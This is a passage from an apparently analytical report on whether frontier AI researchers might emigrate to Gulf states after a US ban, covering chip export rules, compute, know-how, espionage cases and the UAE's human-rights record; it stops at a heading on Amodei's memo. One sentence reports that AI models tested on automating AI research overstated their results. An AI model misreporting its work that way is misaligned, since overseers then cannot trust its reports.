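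Those two buildings would hold about 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to an analyst's estimate in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. Epoch AI equates the first phase to 253,000 of the older H100 chips, a common unit for comparing computing power. Anthropic's million Trainium2 chips would equal roughly 650,000 H100s.

The chips in Abu Dhabi could repeat the training of GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25 operations) in two or three days if they ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, which is typical for a large training run. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly what outsiders estimate xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025, would take about two months.

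So the first phase could train a very capable model, but newcomers probably wouldn't get to use it. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips. That could change if an American ban forced OpenAI to stop training and running advanced models. G42 would then own a very expensive data centre without a tenant, and some of OpenAI's former researchers would know how to use it.

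### Which sponsors can get American chips?

The rule that eased chip exports to the UAE took effect on July 10, 2026, but most buyers there still need a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) exempts Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta but not Anthropic.

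The exemption for government agencies covers the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors and grantees. Awkwardly, a team of departing researchers could have chips without a licence if it joined the defence ministry, as the Emirati general proposed to the Pentagon's software engineers, but would have to apply for approval if it used an Emirati government grant to start its own company. The Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide on such applications within 30 days.

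G42 and Core42 could lose their exemption on April 6, 2027. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep it. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule doesn't define "become U.S. companies."

A new company could also try to rent chips. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new limits on renting aimed at China. Data centres anywhere now need licensed chips if they provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule would not cover a company that emigrants founded in Abu Dhabi.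 However, the July exemption requires every end user of the chips to have approval, and lawyers could argue about whether a company renting the chips counts as an end user.

The UAE would also have to consider Washington's reaction. It got the chips in return for cutting its AI ties with China and investing in American data centres. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made G42's first large purchase conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. If an Emirati laboratory openly hired people to do work that Congress had banned, the UAE could lose chips worth far more to it than a few researchers.

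### War and money

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has made the Gulf a riskier place to keep chips. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of its supposed location.

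Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Emirati authorities will probably spread the later phases of the project over several sites, and may put some facilities underground or inside mountains. The first phase is going ahead with extra protection, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading the chips out makes them harder to destroy but harder to use together, because chips working on one training run have to exchange data constantly.

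Money is less of an obstacle in Abu Dhabi than almost anywhere else a researcher might go. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion and of the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion. Leicht doubts that other democracies could match American capital markets, but Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds manage well over a trillion dollars. A frontier researcher who moved to London or Toronto would find more good colleagues than in Abu Dhabi, but would probably have to work for an American company again to get enough chips.

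### How much can people remember?

Redwood Research argues that the expertise individuals memorise is "probably insufficient to compete with other US-based companies". It gives no evidence for this claim, which is one sentence in an essay mostly about chips and export law. Competing with those companies is also a demanding standard. If a ban stopped all the American companies, emigrants would only have to get back to where they had been when the ban began.

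The size of frontier AI teams supports Redwood Research's argument. Meta's paper on Llama 3 credits more than 500 people. Someone who filtered the training data for such a model may know little about how colleagues kept thousands of chips working together. The people already in Abu Dhabi could fill only some of the gaps in expertise. Its AI university, MBZUAI, had about 80 faculty members and 200 researchers by mid-2024, according to *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (2025), but they were spread across subjects ranging from computer vision to Arabic.

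Emigrants would also leave behind their employer's training code, cleaned data and records of failed experiments. The records of failures may be the worst loss, since without them a new laboratory would have to pay to test the same ideas again. Taking the model weights would save most of this work but would normally be theft of trade secrets. That is still the case after the November rule, which Morrison Foerster notes abolished the Biden administration's export-control category for weights.

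Open models can replace some of what emigrants leave behind. Chinese developers publish the weights of models that are only some months behind the American frontier, so researchers who move don't have to start from scratch. MBZUAI's newest models are licensed for anyone to use and modify. The university's institute had also promised to publish the training data, but Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found it still missing the day after the release.

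### Start-ups and DeepSeek

Anthropic is a strong counterexample to Redwood Research's claim. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 without OpenAI's code or weights. About three years later, in March 2024, its Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on most standard benchmarks. Elon Musk's xAI, announced in July 2023 with a team from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other laboratories, was faster. Its Grok 3 was close to the frontier by February 2025.

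Both companies could buy or rent as many chips as they could pay for, and both kept hiring from the laboratories their founders had left. A new laboratory in Abu Dhabi would need a sponsor to provide the chips, and each additional recruit would have to move country. The French start-up Mistral may be a better guide to what happens outside the United States. It had a good model within months but has mostly trailed the American leaders since.

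These are also the companies that people remember. Other experienced founders with plenty of money have failed to build a lasting frontier laboratory, even in California. Inflection AI, whose founders included a co-founder of DeepMind, raised about $1.5 billion before Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Amazon did much the same that June with Adept, a start-up founded by former Google and OpenAI researchers.

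DeepSeek's success with a largely home-grown team weakens the idea that a laboratory needs people from the American companies. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent model of this kind. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model on which R1 is built, at $5.6 million, using 2,048 chips, but that figure excludes earlier research and experiments. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would be another way to acquire know-how without hiring anyone.

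If a good team can get close to the frontier from published work, researchers who move can probably do so too, given enough chips and colleagues. But what they remember from their previous work would then be worth less to a sponsor that already has a good team. So China would gain less from each recruit than the UAE, which has few people of its own who could do what DeepSeek did.

Some know-how seems to pass only from person to person. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that none had succeeded from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. One experienced visitor could supply the know-how a laboratory lacked to build a laser, but a frontier model has far more parts than any one person knows.

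### What the UAE has built so far

The UAE has used recruited staff to build large models since at least 2023. The gaps in the table are rough judgements based on when American companies released models of similar ability.

| Model | Builder | Released | Parameters | Likely gap to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | TII | September 2023 | 180 billion | 6 to 10 months |
| K2-65B | MBZUAI and partners | May 2024 | 65 billion | About 18 months |
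| K2-V2 | MBZUAI | December 2025 | 70 billion | A year or more |
| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI | September 2026 | 375 billion | Perhaps 6 to 12 months |

Falcon 180B performed somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but TII didn't follow it with anything as ambitious. Several of the early Falcon team left to found Adaptive ML, and the institute's next general model, released in May 2024, had only 11 billion parameters. TII may simply have preferred models that are cheaper to run, but a laboratory that depends on recruited staff can lose experience as quickly as it gained it if those staff leave.

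MBZUAI went on to build larger models. *K2-V2* (2025) describes its model as competitive with the best open-weight models of about the same size, though the best closed models are well ahead of those. The largest K2 Horizon model scored 47 points on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

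That improvement didn't come from more computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The largest K2 Horizon model uses 23 billion of its parameters at a time, and *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic model built on top of it, says that MBZUAI trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (23 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

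Falcon 180B used all of its parameters for each of its 3.5 trillion training tokens, which took almost 4 × 10^24 operations. So MBZUAI built a far better model in 2026 with about half the computing power TII had used in 2023, not counting the final stages of training. Better methods and data made this possible, and people who move abroad can take their knowledge of both with them.

Much of that knowledge was public, though. K2 Horizon uses a design that DeepSeek published in 2024, which splits the network into many small "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token, plus one that is always active. Part of the K2 team is also outside the UAE, since the institute behind it has sites in Silicon Valley and Paris.

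The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would not have covered K2 Horizon, which used about a fifth of the bill's threshold for computing power and about a tenth of the computing power of GPT-4. Only a much lower limit, such as the 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty, would have covered it.

### If AI does the research

AI systems now do some of the work that a sponsor would hire researchers for. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

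AI could make a small team of emigrants more productive. If it led 26 per cent of their work and that part took none of their time, ten people could do the work of 13 or 14. The real gain would be smaller because they would have to check the results. They would also have lost access to Anthropic's internal models, and after a ban like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, they might have to rely on Chinese or Emirati models.

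Automation could also make the emigrants less valuable, since a sponsor could run more copies of a model instead of hiring. But AI can't yet replace people who know how to improve training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results.

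A researcher who knew an unpublished method of this kind could explain it to a new employer in an afternoon, giving the employer something its AI could not work out. But an explanation might not be enough. Epoch AI also tested two newer models with prior knowledge of the method, and they did better but still didn't fully solve the task. This suggests that experience of making a method work is still valuable after the idea is public.

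Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew so fast in 2026 that this could change within a year. If AI did nine tenths of the work without supervision, ten emigrants could do the work of a hundred. But AI systems doing research need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, so a team with 1,000 chips would still get far less done than one with 100,000.

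## How could a researcher's move harm national security?

A researcher's move damages national security only if somebody uses what the researcher knows or makes against the home country, its allies or its people. A strong AI laboratory in Abu Dhabi would not by itself harm the United States. Many foreign laboratories build good models, and Americans use some of them. A move could lead to such harm in four main ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

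### Four routes to harm

A researcher who moves abroad can speed up another state's programme. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company that helped to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He went home in 1975 with copied designs and knowledge of which firms supplied the parts, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme on them. Iran was still running centrifuges based on Khan's designs more than 30 years after he took them. AI methods go out of date much faster. If an engineer tells a new employer about an unpublished way to train a model with half the chips, and other laboratories work it out six months later, the employer has gained at most a six-month advantage.

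**A researcher could reveal a former employer's security and plans.** Someone who has spent three years at a laboratory may know who can copy the model weights, which security rules staff ignore and which colleagues are unhappy or in debt. That knowledge could help someone steal a model, though not train one, and stolen weights are worth far more than anything a person can remember. When somebody leaves, a company can change its passwords and procedures, but it can't easily replace the colleagues that person knows about. US prosecutors say that Monica Witt, a former Air Force counterintelligence agent who defected to Iran in 2013, gathered information on her old colleagues so that Iranian hackers could target them, though she has never stood trial.

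**A researcher could work on the sponsor's weapons or surveillance.** This often doesn't take a frontier researcher. An ordinary engineer with an open Chinese model could probably build a system that sorts intercepted messages. Frontier skills would matter more for training a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos 5. A sponsor that could train one would depend less on foreign hackers and spyware companies.

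**The knowledge could reach a third state.** A sponsor could trade what it learned to China, or Chinese spies could steal it from a laboratory with weaker security than the one the researcher left. The researcher could also move again. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and moved much of the equipment through trading companies in Dubai. Nobody has shown that Emirati rulers took part. The network seems to have favored Dubai because goods passed through its ports with few checks.

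### Project Raven

The best-documented case of direct work for a sponsor state is Project Raven, a hacking operation that served the UAE's equivalent of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Emirati firm DarkMatter employed former US intelligence staff for the operation.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Lori Stroud, a former NSA analyst, joins the project in Abu Dhabi. CyberPoint, a contractor from Baltimore, supplies its American staff under a US export licence |
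| Around the start of 2016 | The UAE moves the work to DarkMatter, and the Americans must join the Emirati firm or go home |
| 2016 and 2017 | The team uses Karma, a tool that breaks into iPhones without the owner clicking on anything |
| 2017 | Stroud finds Americans among the targets, objects and leaves |
| January 2019 | Reuters reveals the project |
| September 2021 | Three former members settle with US prosecutors |
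| March 2022 | Congress restricts work by former intelligence staff for foreign governments |

Managers first told recruits that the mission was defensive. In a second briefing, they explained that the team attacked other people's systems and that the UAE would never admit the team existed. Zero Day reports that the team hacked other nations and members of royal families as well as dissidents and journalists. The targets included the emir of Qatar, a Turkish deputy prime minister, the Yemeni Nobel laureate Tawakkol Karman and the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor, whom the UAE later imprisoned.

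Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, so people the US government had trained were helping one of its partners spy on the leader of another. Some of the other targets were American.

In the 2021 settlement, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke agreed to pay about $1.7 million between them to resolve charges under export-control and computer-hacking laws. Prosecutors said the men had kept working at DarkMatter despite repeated warnings that they needed a new licence. The men accepted a lifetime ban on US security clearances and limits on their future work, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if they kept to the terms. The 2022 law made many former intelligence staff wait 30 months before working for a foreign government, but it doesn't cover people who have only worked for AI companies.

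Project Raven shows that a sponsor can change the job after people have moved, and that some of them will go along with it, though several Americans refused to transfer to DarkMatter. An AI researcher might not get such a clear choice. Stroud could see whom her team was hacking, but someone who trains an Arabic language model for a state-owned company may never find out that an intelligence agency is using a copy of it.

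### The offer to the Pentagon's software team

The journalist Kim Zetter, who writes Zero Day, says the Emirati general who tried to hire the Defense Digital Service in 2025 had the Pentagon's permission. He contacted the defence attaché's office, which handles liaison, and it apparently had no objection. His first email came from a Hotmail address, and one of the service's staff believed it was real only because the attaché's office was involved.

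Both people who met the general in Washington had worked on classified military projects, including Task Force Lima, which looked for ways to use AI across the Defense Department. The general brought Alex Kipman, head of the Abu Dhabi company Analog AI, to talk about life there. G42 had launched Analog AI the year before. One of the former staff at the meeting learned of this connection, and of the earlier American warnings about G42, only when Zetter told him.

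Zetter got no answers from the White House, the House committee on competition with China, Kipman or the general's assistant. So it isn't clear whether any official considered what the team knew before the general made his offer.

The episode is good evidence that the UAE wants foreigners for military AI, but it doesn't show that the UAE has recruited any, since no member of the team is known to have accepted. Some of the other approaches Zetter describes sound more worrying, because an engineer who would turn down a foreign general might well accept a job from a company that hid who was paying for it. Recruiters on LinkedIn and Reddit offered the staff twice their government salary, and some wouldn't say which country they were in. One company said it was British, but British colleagues could find no trace of it.

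### G42 and China

American worries about the UAE passing technology on have centred on G42. In late 2023, intelligence officials warned about the company's ties to the Chinese government, which Zero Day described as "unspecified". G42's Chinese investments were better known, and included a reported $100 million stake in ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

In early 2024, the House committee alleged more specifically that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, ran or was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies whose technology had military uses. Xiao had reportedly held a senior post at Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary that in 2017 announced a deal with the Chinese company Huawei to develop surveillance technology for police forces. His career is also an example of the kind of move that worries Washington, since he reportedly became a US citizen after studying and working in America,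 then gave up his US citizenship for Emirati citizenship. G42 denied the committee's allegations.

In early 2024, G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments and was removing Huawei equipment from its systems. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board, under an agreement supported by the US and UAE governments. In the 2025 deal over the Abu Dhabi campus, the UAE promised to stop American technology from leaving the country.

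The Microsoft investment is public, and the US government evidently trusted G42 enough to exempt it from chip licences in July 2026. But officials have not published the intelligence behind their warnings or the results of any inspection since, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 ever gave China anything important or how completely it has cut its ties.

These assurances also work better for hardware than for people. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't check what an engineer explained to a visitor over dinner, and the engineer might not know that the visitor worked for a Chinese company.

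### The listening device at OpenAI

In October 2026, reports of an alleged spy at OpenAI drew attention to employees who leak secrets while still on staff. The company's security team had found a recorder on September 30, plugged into the back of a conference room television. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors say that executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government, and that Alfozan had no authority to attend those discussions.

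He allegedly came back on October 5 to check on the device, but it was gone. He also left a bag containing a similar recorder in another room, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Saudi Arabia is the only foreign state that prosecutors have linked to Alfozan's case, and they haven't accused it of ordering the recording. Alfozan faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty and is due to go on trial on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

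The evidence about Saudi Arabia comes from prosecutors' attempts to keep the OpenAI employee in jail before trial. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes WhatsApp messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI initiative. In May 2026 the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. He replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He had a one-way ticket for October 12 and a note called "Riyadh tasks", which included finding an apartment. After his arrest, his wife and baby left the country on a flight that a Saudi military official allegedly paid for.

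Some of this may have innocent explanations. Alfozan was due to go to Saudi Arabia on parental leave. His lawyer said the military official was his wife's brother-in-law and that his wife had left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal's coverage. 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案* (2026) notes that the court filing didn't show the royal telling Alfozan to plant a recorder or steal anything, and adds that he was a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm. Prosecutors said he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

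Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his whole bond, which Tse said seemed like a blank cheque. On November 24, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan was to provide half of the money, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

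The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. The alleged bugging, by an employee whom a Saudi royal was trying to hire, may turn out to be espionage, but nobody has shown that yet.

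The messages are interesting even if Alfozan is acquitted, because Gulf states' attempts to recruit from frontier companies rarely become public. The royal asked Alfozan when he would leave OpenAI, and he said not until his stock vested. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that unvested shares are a major reason people stay at American companies.

### Is a spy worse than an emigrant?

A spy inside a company usually does more harm than a researcher who moves abroad openly, at least while the spy remains undetected. The researcher who moves loses access to the company's new work on the day they leave. Suppose, for illustration, that half of what they know goes out of date every six months. After two years, about 6 per cent of it is still useful. A spy who stays at the company for those two years can keep sending new material.

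Spies can also take files. In March 2024, the Department of Justice charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, with copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres in more detail than any emigrant could have remembered.

An emigrant can pass on in person the tacit knowledge that stolen documents leave out, which is a big advantage for the sponsor. Emigrants also usually break no law, so prosecutors can do little about them. But an open departure gives the old employer a chance to change its security, which it doesn't get with an undetected spy.

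Spying and leaving the country often go together. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing before Google discovered the copying. In an earlier case, Twitter confronted an employee, Ali Alzabarah, about looking up users' private information. He allegedly asked his Saudi contacts for help, and according to the Department of Justice, he left the United States the next day and resigned by email on the way. A jury found a former colleague, the US citizen Ahmad Abouammo, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia, as SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia* reports.

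AI companies seem to be taking the problem more seriously. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Researchers interviewed by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, want tighter limits on what employees can access. Such limits would also reduce what researchers who emigrate could take with them.

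### What has happened in frontier AI so far?

All four routes have at least alleged cases in other fields. For frontier AI, they are still mostly conjecture.

| Route | Cases in other fields | Publicly known cases in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a state's programme | Khan in Pakistan; Qian Xuesen in China | Researchers have joined Chinese companies, but the gain to the Chinese state is unknown |
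| Revealing an employer's security and plans | Monica Witt (alleged) | None involving someone who moved abroad |
| Working on weapons or surveillance | Project Raven | None |
| Passing knowledge to a third state | Khan's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea | None; the evidence about G42 is secret |

The empty entries are fairly weak evidence of safety, because frontier AI is only a few years old and Project Raven ran for years before the public heard of it. Still, some of these harms are closer to precedent than others. For a researcher to end up doing military work in the Gulf, a sponsor would only have to repeat what the UAE did with hackers. For a researcher's knowledge to reach China through Abu Dhabi, somebody has to move there, learn or bring something China lacks, and then lose control of it. China can also recruit researchers directly, as Tencent did with Yao Shunyu, and its own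 laboratories are only months behind. The route through the Gulf is therefore less useful to Beijing than the attention it gets in Washington might suggest.

### When the sponsor is a partner

The UAE is a close military partner of the United States. American forces use its Al Dhafra air base, and in 2024 the US government named it a "major defense partner", a status only India had held before. Americans already work for its armed forces with US government permission. The Washington Post found that between 2015 and 2021 the government approved about 95 per cent of more than 500 requests from retired military personnel to take jobs with foreign governments, and the UAE was the most popular employer.

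Some of this work also helps the United States. If an American engineer improved the Emirati systems that detect Iranian drones, the improvements would help protect American troops and the data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI. The UAE also has less need of Huawei if it can hire American experts.

The harm also depends on where the researcher would have gone otherwise. A move from California to Abu Dhabi is probably a loss for American security. But if a ban or a visa refusal has already ruled out California, and the other serious offer is from Beijing, the United States should prefer that the researcher go to Abu Dhabi.

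Partnership makes deliberate harm less likely, but it doesn't stop a partner from pursuing its own quarrels, as the UAE did with Qatar, or a third country from spying. The scientists Britain sent to Los Alamos during the Second World War made important contributions to the first atomic bombs. The Americans had relied on Britain to check the background of one of them, Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the design. Historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its own bomb.

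## Why does the human-rights record of the sponsoring state matter?

A researcher in Abu Dhabi could do serious harm without damaging any American interest, for example by building software that identifies anonymous critics of the UAE's government. The victims would be Emiratis and foreign residents, none of whom can vote the ruling families out. A sponsor's record is evidence of how it might use a researcher's work and how it might treat a researcher who objected. Hiring respected scientists also gives a state prestige and influence, even if their own work is harmless, and its record bears on whether anyone should help it gain them.

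### How the UAE treats its critics

In March 2025 an Emirati court upheld the convictions of 53 human-rights defenders and dissidents, 43 of whom had received life sentences. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* traces the charges to peaceful activism, mainly the founding of an independent advocacy group in 2010. Courts had already convicted most of the defendants on similar grounds in 2013. One defendant, Ahmed Mansoor, whom Project Raven's hackers had targeted, got 15 years. The UAE's state news agency described the advocacy group as a secret terrorist organisation and said the defendants had full legal rights. Amnesty International also judged the trial unfair, and in *The State of the World's Human Rights; United Arab Emirates 2025* it reported enforced disappearances and arbitrary detention of other activists.

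The US State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* lists credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention, censorship and the pursuit of critics abroad by the UAE, and says the government took no credible steps to punish the officials responsible. According to Arab Center Washington DC's *Trump Administration Guts State's Human Rights Reports*, the administration removed important violations by close partners, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, before publication. The published list is therefore probably incomplete, but it is hard to dismiss as the work of people hostile to the UAE.

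The EU has been somewhat more positive. At talks in Abu Dhabi in December 2025, it praised "important reforms" in social and economic rights, including those of women, according to Agence Europe's *EU welcomes country’s reforms on social and economic rights* (2025).

Advanced AI could make surveillance of this kind much cheaper. The UAE has about 10 million people, nearly 90 per cent of them foreigners, who speak dozens of languages. If each person sends 50 messages a day and a censor can read 5,000, reading them all would take 100,000 censors. With enough chips, a language model could do most of that work. The UAE denies spying on activists and journalists, and in 2021 its foreign ministry rejected reports that the government had used the Israeli spyware Pegasus on them.

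### The war in Sudan

The most serious current allegations concern Sudan, where the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. The RSF captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025. The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) described the mass killings there as "indicators of a genocidal path".

In September 2026 the same mission found reasonable grounds to believe that people and companies "operating from, registered in, or linked to" the UAE had played a significant role in recruiting, paying and transporting foreign fighters for the RSF, according to Africanews' *Transnational network fuelling war in Sudan, UN report claims* (2026). *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that up to 2,000 Colombian contractors had helped to operate drones and other advanced weapons. Equipment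 in RSF areas matched systems that other countries had exported to the UAE, according to Sudan Tribune (2026).

The UAE says it is "not involved in the civil war in Sudan" and has armed neither side (Al-Monitor, *UN's Sudan probe says foreign fighters fuelling conflict*, 2026). The National (2026) reports that the UAE told the UN mission it had investigated entities under its jurisdiction and found nothing linking them to mercenaries in Sudan, and that the mission welcomed the UAE's stated commitment to international law.

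The evidence has become stronger since 2025, when a different group of UN experts tracked regular flights from the UAE to Chad but could not tell what was on board. They thought it "premature" to infer that the flights carried arms (Middle East Eye, *UN report says multiple flights leaving UAE provide support Sudan paramilitaries*). The Emirati mission to the UN overstated this finding when it said the experts' report refuted the accusations (Rasheed, *UN report refutes Sudanese army claims, UAE Permanent Mission issues statement*). The International Court of Justice didn't settle the matter either, because it dismissed Sudan's genocide case against the UAE for lack of jurisdiction (JURIST, *UN rights office says RSF atrocities committed during capture of Sudan city*).

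In its published wording, the mission does not say that the Emirati government ordered any of this. Human Rights Watch, however, believes that a company acting as a proxy for the UAE recruited the Colombians, and it reports that the RSF has used munitions the Emirati military had bought.

For an AI researcher, two details matter more than who gave the orders. The first is that weapons sold to the UAE seem to have reached a force that commits atrocities, and a model for guiding drones would be much easier to pass on than a drone. The second is that some of the Colombians have said recruiters promised them work as guards in the UAE and then sent them to Sudan.

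### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's record is worse than the UAE's in some respects. It executed about 350 people in each of 2024 and 2025, whereas the UAE executes a few a year. In 2018 Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. US intelligence concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to capture or kill him, which the prince denies.

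The case of Saad Almadi may be relevant to an engineer considering a job in Riyadh. Almadi, a retired Saudi-American project manager, had posted a few mildly critical tweets from his home in Florida. Saudi police arrested him when he visited family in 2021, and a court sentenced him to 16 years in prison. Saudi Arabia released him in 2023 but did not let him leave the country until November 2025. A Saudi-born researcher with an American passport would have reason to check years of old posts before accepting a job there.

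### What could happen to the researcher?

Most foreigners in the UAE depend on an employer for their right to live there, under a sponsorship system called *kafala*. When a job ends, the employer cancels the work visa, and the worker has a limited time to find another sponsor or leave. Human Rights Watch reports that employers confiscate passports, withhold wages and file false "absconding" complaints against workers who leave, which can lead to detention and deportation. The government has banned passport confiscation and made it easier to change jobs, but it still bans trade unions.

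These abuses mostly affect builders, cleaners and domestic workers. An AI researcher with savings, a lawyer and several job offers is in a far stronger position. A researcher with a ten-year golden visa doesn't need an employer's sponsorship, but still needs the state's permission to stay. If the employer is a state laboratory or a company run by the national security adviser, the visa may not make the researcher much more independent of the employer.

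The UAE's speech laws also apply to highly paid foreigners. Under the 2021 cybercrime law, spreading false news or rumours online carries at least a year in prison, and at least two if the post stirs up public opinion against the authorities. Human Rights Watch says courts have imprisoned both citizens and foreign residents over social media posts. The UAE can also pursue people for what they write abroad. In January 2025 Lebanon handed the Egyptian-Turkish poet Abdulrahman Youssef al-Qardawi to the UAE over a post he made in Syria criticising several Arab governments.

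The UAE imprisoned Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student at Durham University, over his research. He had lived in the UAE and returned in 2018 to interview people about its security policy. Officers arrested him at Dubai airport on May 5 as he was leaving. He spent most of the next six months in solitary confinement, where he says his captors drugged him and made him sign a confession in Arabic, which he couldn't read. In November a court took about five minutes to sentence him to life in prison for spying. The UAE's president pardoned him five days later, after an outcry in Britain, but officials still insisted that he was a spy, which he and Britain deny.

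Hedges studied a much more sensitive subject than machine learning, so his case is weak evidence of the ordinary risks of working at MBZUAI. The UAE more often refuses unwelcome academics entry. In 2015 it barred Andrew Ross, a New York University professor who had criticised the treatment of migrant workers, even though Abu Dhabi paid for his university's campus there. But an AI researcher who worked for the security services might learn far more sensitive things than Hedges did.

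A researcher could usually refuse a task legally by resigning, because Emirati labour law lets employees leave with one to three months' notice. However, their contract may include a non-compete clause of up to two years. A researcher who had left California because of a ban also could not go back and resume the work, so the sponsor would have more power over them than over one who had moved for the money.

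**Publishing a safety concern** would be harder. Researchers at MBZUAI publish regularly, and a paper on making language models more honest would worry nobody. But if an engineer found that police were using a model to select people for arrest and that it often picked the wrong ones, telling a reporter could break both the rumours law and the penal code, which makes revealing professional secrets a crime. Regulations introduced in 2024 in Abu Dhabi's financial free zone protect some whistleblowers, mainly those who report financial crime or breaches of the zone's own rules. California's SB 53, by contrast, protects employees who report catastrophic risks from frontier models. No AI researcher is known to have gone to prison in the UAE for reporting a safety problem, but fear could have kept researchers from reporting one.

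**Leaving the country** doesn't normally require an employer's permission. But prosecutors can impose a travel ban during a criminal case, and a creditor can ask a court for one over an unpaid debt, so someone who resigned with a large car loan could be stopped from leaving. Lori Stroud, the former NSA analyst who found Americans among Project Raven's targets, told Reuters that after she objected, managers took her phones and passport, and she had to wait two months before she could go home.

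Nationality also makes a difference. Hedges's government was willing to protest, and the UAE wanted good relations with it. An Indian or Pakistani researcher might get less help. An openly gay researcher of any nationality would face a legal risk, since the penal code bans sex between men.

### Amodei's memo

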